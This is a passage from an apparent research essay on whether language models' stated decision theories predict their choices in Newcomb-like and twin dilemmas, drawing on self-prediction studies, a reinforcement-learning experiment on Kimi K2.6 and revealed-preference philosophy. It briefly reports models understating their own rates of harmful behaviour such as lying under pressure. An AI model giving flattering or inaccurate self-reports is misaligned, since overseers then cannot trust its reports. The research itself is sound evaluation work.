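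This is the best evidence that a model's reports and choices can have a common cause. But the scores for the two groups overlap, so the measure can't establish this for an individual model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but scores low might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but have a different cause from its choices. The experiment did not test whether such a model's reports fail sooner when the options change, which would matter to a forecaster. The preferences were also simple sums that training had just instilled, whereas a model picks up its views on decision theory from a large and varied literature.

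### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

Privileged access is a model's ability to report facts about itself that an outsider with the same behavioural record could not infer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should judge its own state better than another model can from the same external information. Someone forecasting a model's choices needs to make a similar comparison, because a report that an outsider could have inferred from the record adds no new information.

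In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They asked each model to predict a property of an answer it had not yet given, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour wealth. They fine-tuned each model on such facts about itself, and a second model on the same facts about the first. Both models then predicted the first model's answers on new tasks.

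Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples did not close the gap, because its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

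Self-predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed, which would not have happened if the model had copied its self-description from earlier text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new answers.

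Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally working out what they would answer and then identifying the property they were asked about. Singh and colleagues would not count this as introspection in a strong sense, which they think requires a model to represent its own processing as such. A forecaster can ignore that requirement, because a correct prediction is just as useful if it comes from simulation.

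A more practical limit on self-simulation is response length. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict a property of a long response, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Current models often reason at length before choosing in a Newcomb-like problem, and they can't easily run through that reasoning before answering a short question about their choice. The fine-tuned models also showed no clear improvement at coordinating with copies of themselves, which is the ability closest to what a twin dilemma requires.

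Llama lost this advantage when predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would change its answer. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of such edits on themselves and on each other.

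Training made the models much better at predicting whether an edit would change their answers, but each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did, so there was no sign of privileged access. Both models are small, and larger ones might do better. Still, predicting the effect of an edit is closer to forecasting a choice in a new dilemma than predicting the second character of an answer is.

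### Self-descriptions that fit any model

Binder and colleagues' models predicted single answers after special training. A model asked which decision theory it follows must instead describe its behaviour across many situations, usually without such training. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested 12 models on nine sets of situations, covering behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules during agentic tasks.

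In each set, they measured how often a model behaved in a certain way under different conditions. In one, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many exam subjects. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated them with the actual rates across conditions.

| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
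| Model's prediction about itself, after seeing its own rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, after seeing the same rates | 0.28 |
| Model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
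| Average of other models' actual rates | 0.53 |

The second and third rows come close to comparing self-knowledge with extrapolation from past choices. Given the same behavioural record, the outside analyst predicted the model's behaviour better than the model did. The models' predictions also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

Blandfort and Pawar also measured incremental validity, with other models' behaviour as the baseline. Predictions based on a model's description of itself added nothing detectable. Predictions made after seeing the test questions added a little (partial correlation 0.12), but some of that could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not significantly better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the estimates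 are too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when a high rate would be harmful. Self-flattery is less likely on Newcomb's problem, but a model might understate its willingness to give in to blackmail.

These results give a reason to be cautious about the unanimous preference for FDT that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol expressed. Although the models come from different companies, they could agree because they absorbed the same view from the same texts or because both follow FDT, so their agreement doesn't show whether their statements reflect how they choose. A forecaster could learn more from two models that state different theories, by checking whether each model's statement predicts its own choices better than the other model's.

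Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model computes the property of a single answer while producing it, whereas a general tendency exists only in the model's parameters and no single computation represents it. A decision rule is such a tendency. However, Plunkett and colleagues' models could report the weights that governed dozens of their choices. The models learned those weights through concentrated training on named agents, which may make the weights easier to report than a tendency that emerged from training as a whole.

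### Asking what would change the answer

A forecaster might get around this problem by asking a model where its choice would switch, as with the accuracy threshold for taking one box. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models are bad at answering such questions. Seven models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's answer for every possible profile (1,920 in the income task), so they knew exactly where its answer switched. They then asked the model to change a profile so that its answer would be the opposite.

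When the models could change a profile as much as they liked, 97% of their new income profiles reversed their answer. But they often made far larger changes than necessary. In 46% of the cases where OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% of the new income profiles reversed the answer. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest effective change about 15% of the time.

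Randomness was not the main cause of the failures. When the income question was reworded 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Difficulty in measuring the size of a change was not the main cause either, since o3 did this perfectly in a separate test. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B often discussed the prediction as if another model had made it, which suggests another cause. Instructing it to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

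The models are from 2025 or earlier, and no formula gives the point where an income prediction should switch. In Newcomb's problem, a model can calculate the threshold and apply it when it chooses, so the threshold it states could be accurate without any insight into itself. A forecaster can check the stated threshold by giving the model versions of the problem where the predictor's accuracy is just above or just below it. A stated threshold deserves much less trust in a dilemma without a formula, such as how similar a copy must be before the model counts on it to cooperate.

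### Training Kimi K2.6 to defect

The most direct evidence about decision theory comes from the experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance of itself. In one version, two vendors decide at the same time whether to hold or slash their prices. Each gets 1 point if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 points and the other loses 1. The prompts did not contain words such as "cooperate", "twin" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the problem.

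The researchers used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-scoring attempts more likely in future. At each step, Kimi made 16 attempts at each dilemma, and each attempt's score was its average result against the other 15. Suppose 90% of attempts cooperate. In a large group, a cooperating attempt then scores

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8,

and a defecting attempt scores

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

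The average is 0.9, so training makes defection more likely and cooperation less likely. The same holds for any mixture of the two, even though a group scores 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. Training stopped after 70 steps, when Kimi's behaviour had settled.

This training made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. Kimi switched from the EDT answer to the CDT answer on 24 DTBench questions, only three of which were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were abstract, and three were stag hunts, in which each player gains most by cooperating if the others do too. Kimi still answered almost 90% of the factual questions correctly, so it had not simply forgotten what the theories recommend.

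Training on choices can therefore change the decision theory a model states, which would be surprising if its statements were unrelated to its choices. Similarly, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models described themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning made them so, and as less harmful after further training reversed the change, though the effect was weaker in models trained on code.

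But Kimi's training reinforced whole attempts, including the written reasoning, and the reasoning in attempts that ended in defection tended to follow causal decision theory (CDT). Kimi may have come to favour CDT in discussion because it had practised arguing for it. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by training on choices without written reasoning. Repeating the Kimi experiment that way would show whether training on choices alone is enough to change the theory the model states.

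The experiment also doesn't show that Kimi's stated theory predicts its choices. The researchers did not use Kimi's statements to forecast particular answers, and training can shift both statements and choices without making either a good predictor of the other. About two thirds of the answers that had favoured EDT did not change. Kimi's most common answer to the question about the LessWrong survey was still "EDT", so a forecaster who relied on it would have missed that Kimi had learned to defect against its twin.

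Even an accurate report of "EDT" may not be enough to predict a model's choice in this game, because EDT's recommendation depends on how much information the model has about its own policy. Suppose a model is certain that it either always cooperates or always defects, but can't tell which. Its choice then reveals what its twin will do, so its expected score is 1 point if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. If the model is instead certain that it cooperates exactly 70% of the time, its choice provides no new information about its twin, and defecting is worth 1 point more than cooperating.

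In between, a model might think every rate of cooperation from 0% to 100% equally likely. Its twin then cooperates with probability 2/3 if the model cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point and defecting 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT recommends defecting. A model that learned its own rate of cooperation could therefore switch from cooperating to defecting while truthfully stating the same theory.

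## What could a report reveal that choices on a finite battery cannot?

A model can truthfully say that it follows evidential decision theory and still be hard to predict in a twin dilemma, so even a true report helps a forecaster only if it changes the forecast.

### When a report adds information

Let B be a model's choices on the battery, S its report, and Y its choice in a new dilemma. The report adds information about the new choice when

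P(Y | B, S) ≠ P(Y | B).

In other words, someone who already knows the battery choices would give the new choice a different probability after reading the report.

Suppose a model has taken one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperated with its twin, which leaves EDT and FDT about equally likely. It now faces counterfactual mugging, where the coin has landed tails and the predictor asks for $100. EDT recommends refusing, and FDT, read as an updateless theory, recommends paying. A forecaster who knows only the two earlier choices should put the chance of payment at about 50%.

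The forecaster then asks the model for its decision theory, and it says "FDT". Suppose that such statements are right 80% of the time, whichever of the two rules a model follows, and that models always do what their rule recommends. The probability that this one follows FDT, and so will pay, becomes

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The gain can also be measured in bits. If an event has probability p, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

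H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Uncertainty about which of two options a model will choose is 1 bit when the forecast is 50% and about 0.72 bits when it is 80%, so a statement that raises the forecast from 50% to 80% removes about 0.28 bits. If models depart from their rule in 5% of dilemmas, the forecast rises only to 77%, and the reduction falls to 0.22 bits.

The same statement is less informative when the forecaster has a better battery. Suppose the model has also paid the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, so the forecaster is already 95% confident in FDT. Hearing "FDT" raises that to 99%, and hearing "EDT" lowers it to 83%. If models always follow their rules, the answer provides about 0.06 bits of information on average. The forecaster will predict payment after either answer, so asking doesn't increase the number of correct forecasts.

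A statement can also be right 80% of the time and add nothing. Suppose that 80% of models with a certain record follow FDT, and that every model says "FDT" because they all learned from the same texts. A forecaster who knows the 80% figure gains nothing by asking. What changes the forecast is the ratio

P(S | FDT, B) / P(S | EDT, B),

which measures how much likelier the statement is from a model that follows FDT than from one with the same record that follows EDT. The ratio is 4 in the mugging example and 1 when every model says "FDT". It is also 1 for a report that anyone could have worked out from the record, which is why evidence of privileged access matters. Claude Fable 5's hundred endorsements of FDT are hard to weigh for the same reason, since nobody knows what Fable would say if it followed EDT.

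### Three reasons why choices may not reveal a rule

Someone who says that choices can't reveal a model's decision rule might mean any of three things.

| Problem | Example | What would help a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The battery is too short. | A model takes both boxes when the predictor is 51% accurate and one box at 60%, so it could switch anywhere in between. | more dilemmas of the same kind, or a report |
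| The battery is of the wrong kind. | A model has answered a thousand Newcomb problems and twin dilemmas, on which EDT and FDT agree. | a different kind of dilemma, or a report |
| Two procedures agree on every possible choice. | One model maximises its expected winnings, and another minimises its expected shortfall from a fixed sum. | nothing, because their choices never differ |

When the battery is too short to show where a model changes its choice, a report such as "I switch at 55%" saves the forecaster a few trials, but running those trials on a language model takes little time or money.

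If the dilemmas in a battery don't distinguish between the decision theories a model might follow, the model's report of its theory can help where more trials of the same kind can't. A single choice in Parfit's hitchhiker can also help, so the report is most valuable when the forecaster can't run that dilemma or hasn't thought of it.

A model's report of how it decides can be true without helping to predict its choices, if a different procedure would always lead to the same choices. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box has expected winnings of $990,000 and taking both has $11,000. The expected shortfalls from the largest possible prize, $1,001,000, are $11,000 for one box and $990,000 for both. A model that maximises expected winnings and a model that minimises expected shortfalls would therefore both take one box. They would also agree in every other dilemma,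 because when winnings are subtracted from a fixed sum, the option with the largest expected winnings always has the smallest expected shortfall. If a model says that it minimises shortfalls, it may be describing its calculation accurately, and researchers who examined its internals might confirm this. But adding the statement S to the battery choices B would not change the prediction, so P(Y | B, S) would equal P(Y | B) for every possible choice Y.

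Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give a similar example. Doubling all of an agent's utilities and adding ten to each doesn't change the agent's choices between gambles. Most economists would say there is no fact about which set of utilities is right.

Real models may not fit this description exactly, because a model that has to subtract has an extra chance to make an arithmetic mistake. Updateless EDT and FDT nearly fit it, so learning which of the two a model follows would seldom help a forecaster.

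DTBench's attitude questions mostly can't separate EDT from FDT, but it doesn't follow that a model's report reveals something no choice could.

### The behaviourist argument

Behaviourists about preference hold that a preference is only a pattern in what an agent chooses. In economics, this view often goes by the name of revealed preference theory. Applied to decision rules, it supports an argument that reports reveal nothing special:

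1. To say that a model follows FDT is only to describe a pattern in its actual and possible choices.
2. If a report implies something new about those choices, further choices can test it.
3. If a report implies nothing new about them, it adds nothing to a theory of what the model chooses.
4. A report is itself a piece of behaviour, which the model produces in response to a question.
5. So a report can only enlarge the battery.

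The first three steps follow Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), *The Case for Mindless Economics*. A passage from the paper, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), sets out the dilemma in steps 2 and 3 and says that only choices can reveal a person's aversion to risk, which no physiological examination could measure. Gul and Pesendorfer would not accept the argument's conclusion, because they want to test economic theories against choices alone and so would leave reports out. A more permissive behaviourist could accept the fourth step, which is especially plausible for language models because they produce both "FDT" and "one box" as text in reply to a prompt.

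The philosopher Johanna Thoma defends a more moderate behaviourism in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She points out that people choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and that economists have also applied choice theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that ignores the causes of choice can cover all these cases. Such a theory is attractive for language models too, since nobody knows much about what happens inside them when they choose.

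The second step is the weak point for a forecaster. Further choices can test a report only after the model has made them, but a forecaster has to predict them beforehand. Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma concerns how economists should confirm a theory, and it doesn't show that reports are useless for forecasting.

Even so, a report is useful when the battery contains only Newcomb problems and twin dilemmas, because the forecaster then needs a different kind of evidence. But the argument shows that a report deserves no special authority just because the model is talking about itself. A forecaster should trust it only as far as similar reports have predicted choices.

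### The mentalist reply

Mentalists hold that preferences and beliefs are real states that cause choices. Dietrich and List defend this view by comparing economics with other sciences. Archaeologists, for example, use pots and other broken objects as evidence for theories about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence for a preference that consists of more than those choices.

Dietrich and List also use a story by the economist Amartya Sen to argue that the difference affects predictions. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When the large apple isn't available, the guest takes the small one. No fixed ranking of the apples explains both choices. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, want the hosts' approval, or have complicated preferences about apples in particular settings. Dietrich and List say that these explanations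 would lead us to expect different answers if we sincerely asked the guest, and perhaps different choices in situations nobody has observed. For instance, if the hosts left the room, a guest who only wanted their approval might take the large apple, while one who valued politeness for its own sake might not.

A description can fit every past choice and still fail to predict a new one. Beck (2024) illustrates this in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* with an example from Thoma. A woman drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to stay calm. An economist who observes her only on days without meetings will conclude that she always prefers coffee. That conclusion fits every choice the economist saw, but it wrongly predicts that she will drink coffee before an important meeting.

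Dietrich and List quote the decision theorist Peter Wakker, who concedes that a model of decision-making doesn't need to get the underlying process right if it only has to predict a limited set of cases chosen in advance. He thinks a model that also gets the process right is better for developments that nobody has foreseen. By that reasoning, a forecaster has little need of a language model's reasons when predicting its choice in another Newcomb problem, but more need of them when predicting its response to the termite letter.

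But the coffee drinker also shows that a true report can fail to predict a new choice. On an ordinary morning, Thoma argues, she needn't have formed a preference as detailed as "coffee unless I have an important meeting". She wants the taste of coffee. If someone asks why she chose it, "I like the taste" is a true and complete answer, but it doesn't reveal that a meeting would change her choice. Likewise, a model might truthfully explain its one-boxing by saying that the predictor modelled its reasoning, but leave out a dislike of giving in to threats that would affect its choice only in a blackmail case.

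### Where the two sides agree

Most of this dispute makes no difference to a forecast. Dietrich and List separate two theses that behaviourists often hold together: that only choices count as evidence, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. A forecaster could accept the second and still use reports as evidence of future choices. Only the first would rule reports out. Dietrich and List say that economists could stipulate it to distinguish their subject from psychology, but that reason doesn't apply to forecasters.

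Both sides also need to know how the agent sees its options. Beck retells Thoma's case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi will predict his later choices badly. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that behaviourists must describe options to fit the agent's beliefs, and calls this a limited mentalism. The same problem arose when Claude Opus 4.5 took one box for a prize of $1,001. Whether that choice fits EDT and FDT depends on how accurate Claude believed the predictor to be, and the only clue to that belief was Claude's explanation.

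Thoma also wants the description to include any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent noticed it. Beck objects that finding those features requires finding out what motivates the agent, which behaviourists hoped to avoid. Whoever is right, a forecaster also has to find out which features matter to the model. A battery with no threats in it can't show whether threats do, and asking the model is one way to find out.

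*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that there is no sharp line between mentalist and behavioural answers to whether economists should study psychology. It argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour, as Dietrich and List suggest, then claims about mental states amount to claims about how an agent would respond to different inputs. A model's policy is a set of such responses. Behaviourists and mentalists can therefore agree that the value of a report depends on how far P(Y | B, S) differs from P(Y | B), and that new choices will show whether the report improved the prediction.

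Strict behaviourists and mentalists still disagree about explanation, and about cases where two procedures always produce the same choices. The behaviourist sees no difference between the procedures for a report to describe, while the mentalist thinks a description of one can be true and a description of the other false. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. If so, that content may be important for understanding an agent, but it won't help forecast choices it doesn't affect.

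### Is there a rule to report?

Asking a model for its decision rule seems to presuppose that it has one. In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein to challenge the idea that there are facts about which rule anyone is following. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5.

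All your earlier sums fit both rules. You could reply that you had a general instruction in mind, such as counting two heaps together. But you have used the word "counting" only finitely many times, so the sceptic can reinterpret that instruction too.

We could likewise invent "quFDT", a rule that agrees with FDT on every dilemma the model has met or discussed and recommends the opposite on all others. The model's choices so far fit both rules, and so does its statement that it follows FDT, because it has used the term "FDT" only about familiar dilemmas. A report therefore can't solve Kripke's problem, which applies to reports as much as to choices.

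Kripke's sceptical problem mostly doesn't affect forecasters, because the sceptic is asking a different question. She allows you to know everything about your past behaviour and thoughts, and asks what fact makes 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, given what you meant by "plus". Kripke rejects the reply that you meant addition because you are disposed to give sums, partly because a disposition concerns what you will say and not what you ought to say. But a forecaster only wants to know what a model will say. Given fixed weights, settings and a prompt, a model has a definite probability of paying, whether or not there is a fact about which rule it means. Kripke also denies that the simplicity of addition answers the sceptic, but simplicity can still be a good reason to expect you to say 125.

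*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies the argument to language models and raises a more practical worry. The way a model learned to use a word can explain why it behaves correctly in contexts close to its training data, but doesn't justify assuming that the word will keep the same meaning far from those contexts. Fable's high score on DTBench's factual questions shows that it applies "FDT" much as experts do in textbook-style problems. In a stranger dilemma, it might sincerely claim to follow FDT but apply the term differently, and a forecaster who applied FDT in the standard way would be wrong. The forecaster could guard against this by asking the model, in a separate conversation, what FDT recommends in that dilemma.

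The philosopher Crispin Wright notes that we usually take people at their word about what they mean or intend, and that they don't have to observe themselves to know it. Yet these claims are answerable to "what one says and does in situations so far unconsidered", much as a claim about a disposition is. "I follow FDT" is a claim of this kind. Wright thinks that people are generally reliable about such states and that philosophers need to explain how. We don't yet know whether language models are reliable about them.

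### Preferences made up on the spot

Psychologists have a more ordinary reason to doubt that a report describes something that existed before the question was asked. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that the evidence favours the view that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them, especially when the options are complex or unfamiliar.

Some of that evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets with chips worth 25 cents each.

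| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips |

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. Each gambler also named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who chose the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the chances of winning and losing when they choose, and on the amounts when they name a price. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran careful experiments to discredit this finding, but people still reversed their preferences. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

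A model's stated decision theory could differ from its choices in the same way. It may weigh philosophical arguments when asked which decision theory it follows, but weigh the payoffs when given a dilemma with dollar amounts. In that case, it would be a mistake to treat one answer as the model's real preference and the other as a distortion of it.

But preferences that people construct can still be predictable. Someone who had watched enough of these gamblers could have predicted, usually correctly, that the next one to choose the safer bet would put a higher price on the long shot. A model's report could likewise be useful without describing a settled rule, as long as whatever leads the model to say "FDT" also affects how it works out the next dilemma.

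How long a constructed preference lasts also matters. Simon et al. (2008) studied how people's preferences shift as they make a decision. The shifts had disappeared a week later in one experiment, and within 15 minutes in another. They conclude that people construct preferences for the decision at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain later decisions. A rule that a language model makes up to answer a question may likewise last no longer than the conversation.

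### Statements that make themselves true

Within a conversation, a rule that a model has stated can strongly influence its later choices, because its earlier words are part of the input it uses to generate the next ones.

Consider two imaginary models facing dilemmas where EDT and FDT disagree. One has a settled rule, FDT, which it always reports correctly and follows in 90% of dilemmas. The other has no settled rule. When asked for its theory, it is equally likely to say "EDT" or "FDT", and it then acts on that answer in 90% of dilemmas. If nobody asks, it is equally likely to make the EDT choice or the FDT choice. A forecaster who relies on the models' statements will get these results.

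| Model | Accuracy, statement and choice in the same conversation | Accuracy, statement and choice in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Settled rule | 90% | 90% |
| No settled rule | 90% | 50% |

Within a single conversation, the two models' statements are equally accurate, and both can improve on a forecast from past choices. P(Y | B, S) can differ from P(Y | B) because a rule caused both the statement and the choice, as in the first model, or because the statement caused the choice, as in the second. The second model had no rule until it produced the statement, so the statement's accuracy can't be evidence that it reported an existing policy.

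Something like this probably happened in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, where some statements stopped predicting behaviour once the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation.

Written reasoning can have a similar effect. When Mythos 5 worked out what FDT recommends and then gave that answer, the analysis may have led it to that answer. A forecast based on such reasoning can be made only once the model has nearly finished choosing, and its success doesn't show that the model would have favoured FDT without the analysis.

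For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a report describes an existing disposition or creates a new one. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker wants to know whether the passenger will pay $1,000 on arrival. If saying "I will pay" makes the passenger do so, the driver has no reason to care whether the disposition existed beforehand. A developer could try to use this effect by writing a rule into a model's instructions. It may not work, since Mahajan and colleagues tried something similar with rankings of values and found no reliable effect.

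The difference matters when the statement is no longer in the model's context. A dilemma that follows a declaration of FDT is a different input from the same dilemma on its own. An AI agent that receives a blackmail letter in the middle of a long task probably won't have just been asked for its decision theory.

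## When should a stated rule forecast better, and how could this be tested?

Someone trying to forecast how an AI agent will respond to a blackmail letter during a long task may have only a rule the model stated in another conversation and a record of its choices in other dilemmas. A simple calculation shows what determines which one predicts better.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in a new dilemma with two options, a model follows its stated rule with probability f = 0.7. Otherwise, its choice has nothing to do with the rule and matches the rule's verdict half the time. The forecaster works out what the rule recommends correctly with probability d = 0.95. A forecast from the statement is then right with probability

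f × d + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

Choice extrapolation has a similar formula. If a pattern in the record carries over to the new dilemma with probability r, and the forecast is otherwise a coin flip, then the forecast is right with probability r + (1 − r) × 0.5. Suppose it is right 92% of the time in dilemmas much like those on record, which means r = 0.84. Suppose it is right only 60% of the time, so r = 0.2, in dilemmas where rules that agreed throughout the battery now disagree, such as the termite letter after a battery of Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma.

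| New dilemmas | Accuracy of statement | Accuracy of past choices |
|---|---|---|
| All close to the battery | 81.5% | 92% |
| One third separate the confounded rules | 81.5% | 81.3% |
| All separate the confounded rules | 81.5% | 60% |

The stated rule forecasts better than past choices only when more than about a third of the new dilemmas separate the rules that fit those choices. A forecaster can also combine the two methods by checking, before the model answers, whether those rules agree about each dilemma. When about a third of the dilemmas separate the rules, using past choices where the rules agree and the stated rule where they disagree gives an accuracy of 88.5%, seven points better than either method alone.

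The coin-flip assumption makes forecasts from the statement look too accurate, because EDT and FDT recommend opposite choices in dilemmas that separate them. If a model says "FDT" but follows EDT 30% of the time, the forecast from its statement is right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. In these dilemmas, the statement then forecasts better than past choices only if the model follows FDT more than 61% of the time, compared with 22% under the coin-flip assumption.

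### How often models follow a rule they state

A follow rate of 0.7 may be too high. Mythos 5 gave FDT's answer in 10 of the 12 cases where it thought FDT and EDT disagreed, but it had worked out FDT's answer in the same transcript.

Evidence from medical decisions suggests a lower rate. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four models read descriptions of patients and chose whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, the models estimated the probability of illness and stated how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be.

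Those costs and a probability make a complete decision rule. Suppose a model's stated costs are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. If the chance of illness is 20%, the expected cost is 0.8 for diagnosing it, 1 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. At 60%, the expected cost of diagnosing the illness falls to 0.4, which is less than the cost of deferring, so the model should diagnose it.

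The researchers also estimated which costs best fitted each model's decisions, and compared how many decisions each set of costs matched.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the particular patient | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

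Picking among the three options at random would match 33% of decisions. A model that followed its stated costs 40% of the time and otherwise chose at random would match 60%, as Llama did. With f = 0.4, the statement in the illustration would be right 68% of the time. It would still predict better than past choices in dilemmas where the rules lead to different choices, but past choices would predict better overall unless those dilemmas made up three quarters of the total.

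The comparison favors past choices because Yamin and colleagues scored the fitted costs on the same decisions used to fit them. Some models also deferred almost every time in some medical areas, so a forecaster who always predicted "defer" would have done well there without knowing any costs. A fairer test would fit the costs on some illnesses and score them on others. Stating a ratio of costs is also harder than naming a decision theory, so models may follow "FDT" more closely than they follow their stated costs.

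### When the statement should do better

Some rules give no verdict in some dilemmas. If v is the share of new dilemmas in which the stated rule does give one, the statement forecasts better than past choices when

v × f × (2d − 1) > r.

In the illustration v is 1, so the left side is 0.63, which lies between the two values of r, 0.2 and 0.84.

A stated rule is more useful for forecasting when new dilemmas differ in structure from earlier ones, because the difference lowers r. In the snack experiment, calibrated reports had a large advantage only when the forecaster had never seen purchases respond to a price change.

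The follow rate f should be higher if the model applies one rule everywhere than if it has a patchwork of habits. The best evidence that capable models can be this consistent is Smolin and Wilder's formula, which predicted decisions in an area left out of the fitting. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the model's other answers combined. This shows that one statement can summarise a good deal of behaviour, although the statement was a belief about a patient or a game, and a decision theory is much more general.

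A precise rule raises v. If the rule doesn't cover half of the new dilemmas, the left side of the inequality falls from 0.63 to 0.315. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, specific intentions predicted behaviour moderately well, while broad personality traits barely predicted it.

How accurately the forecaster applies the rule determines d, and f will be low if the model itself applies the rule incorrectly. Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on DTBench's factual questions, which suggests that the best models can apply a rule correctly in textbook dilemmas.

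The follow rate can also vary with the prompt. Fable reportedly takes one box under some prompts and two under others. A statement is less useful if training has rewarded the model for saying something that doesn't match its choices. Blandfort and Pawar found a sign of this when models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general.

### When past choices should do better

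Past choices predict new ones most reliably when the new dilemma falls between recorded ones on some scale, as 85% similarity falls between 80% and 90%. They also predict well when the new dilemma comes from the same source as a long record of past dilemmas and the model follows one of a limited number of rules.

A record of a model's past choices can show habits that a general statement would hide. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperate with one similar player but seldom with two. A forecaster who had seen both games could predict choices in new games of either kind, while the rule "I cooperate with agents like me" would usually be wrong about games with two similar players. A record can also show regular mistakes, which may be why Grok 4 took one box for a prize of $1,001.

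The conditions under which researchers record the choices also matter. When Yamin and colleagues added the probability of illness to the prompt, models became more decisive and deferred less. Choices recorded without that number would have misled a forecaster about the choices models made with it. Newcomb-like problems usually state the predictor's accuracy, but an agent doing a real task might have to estimate it.

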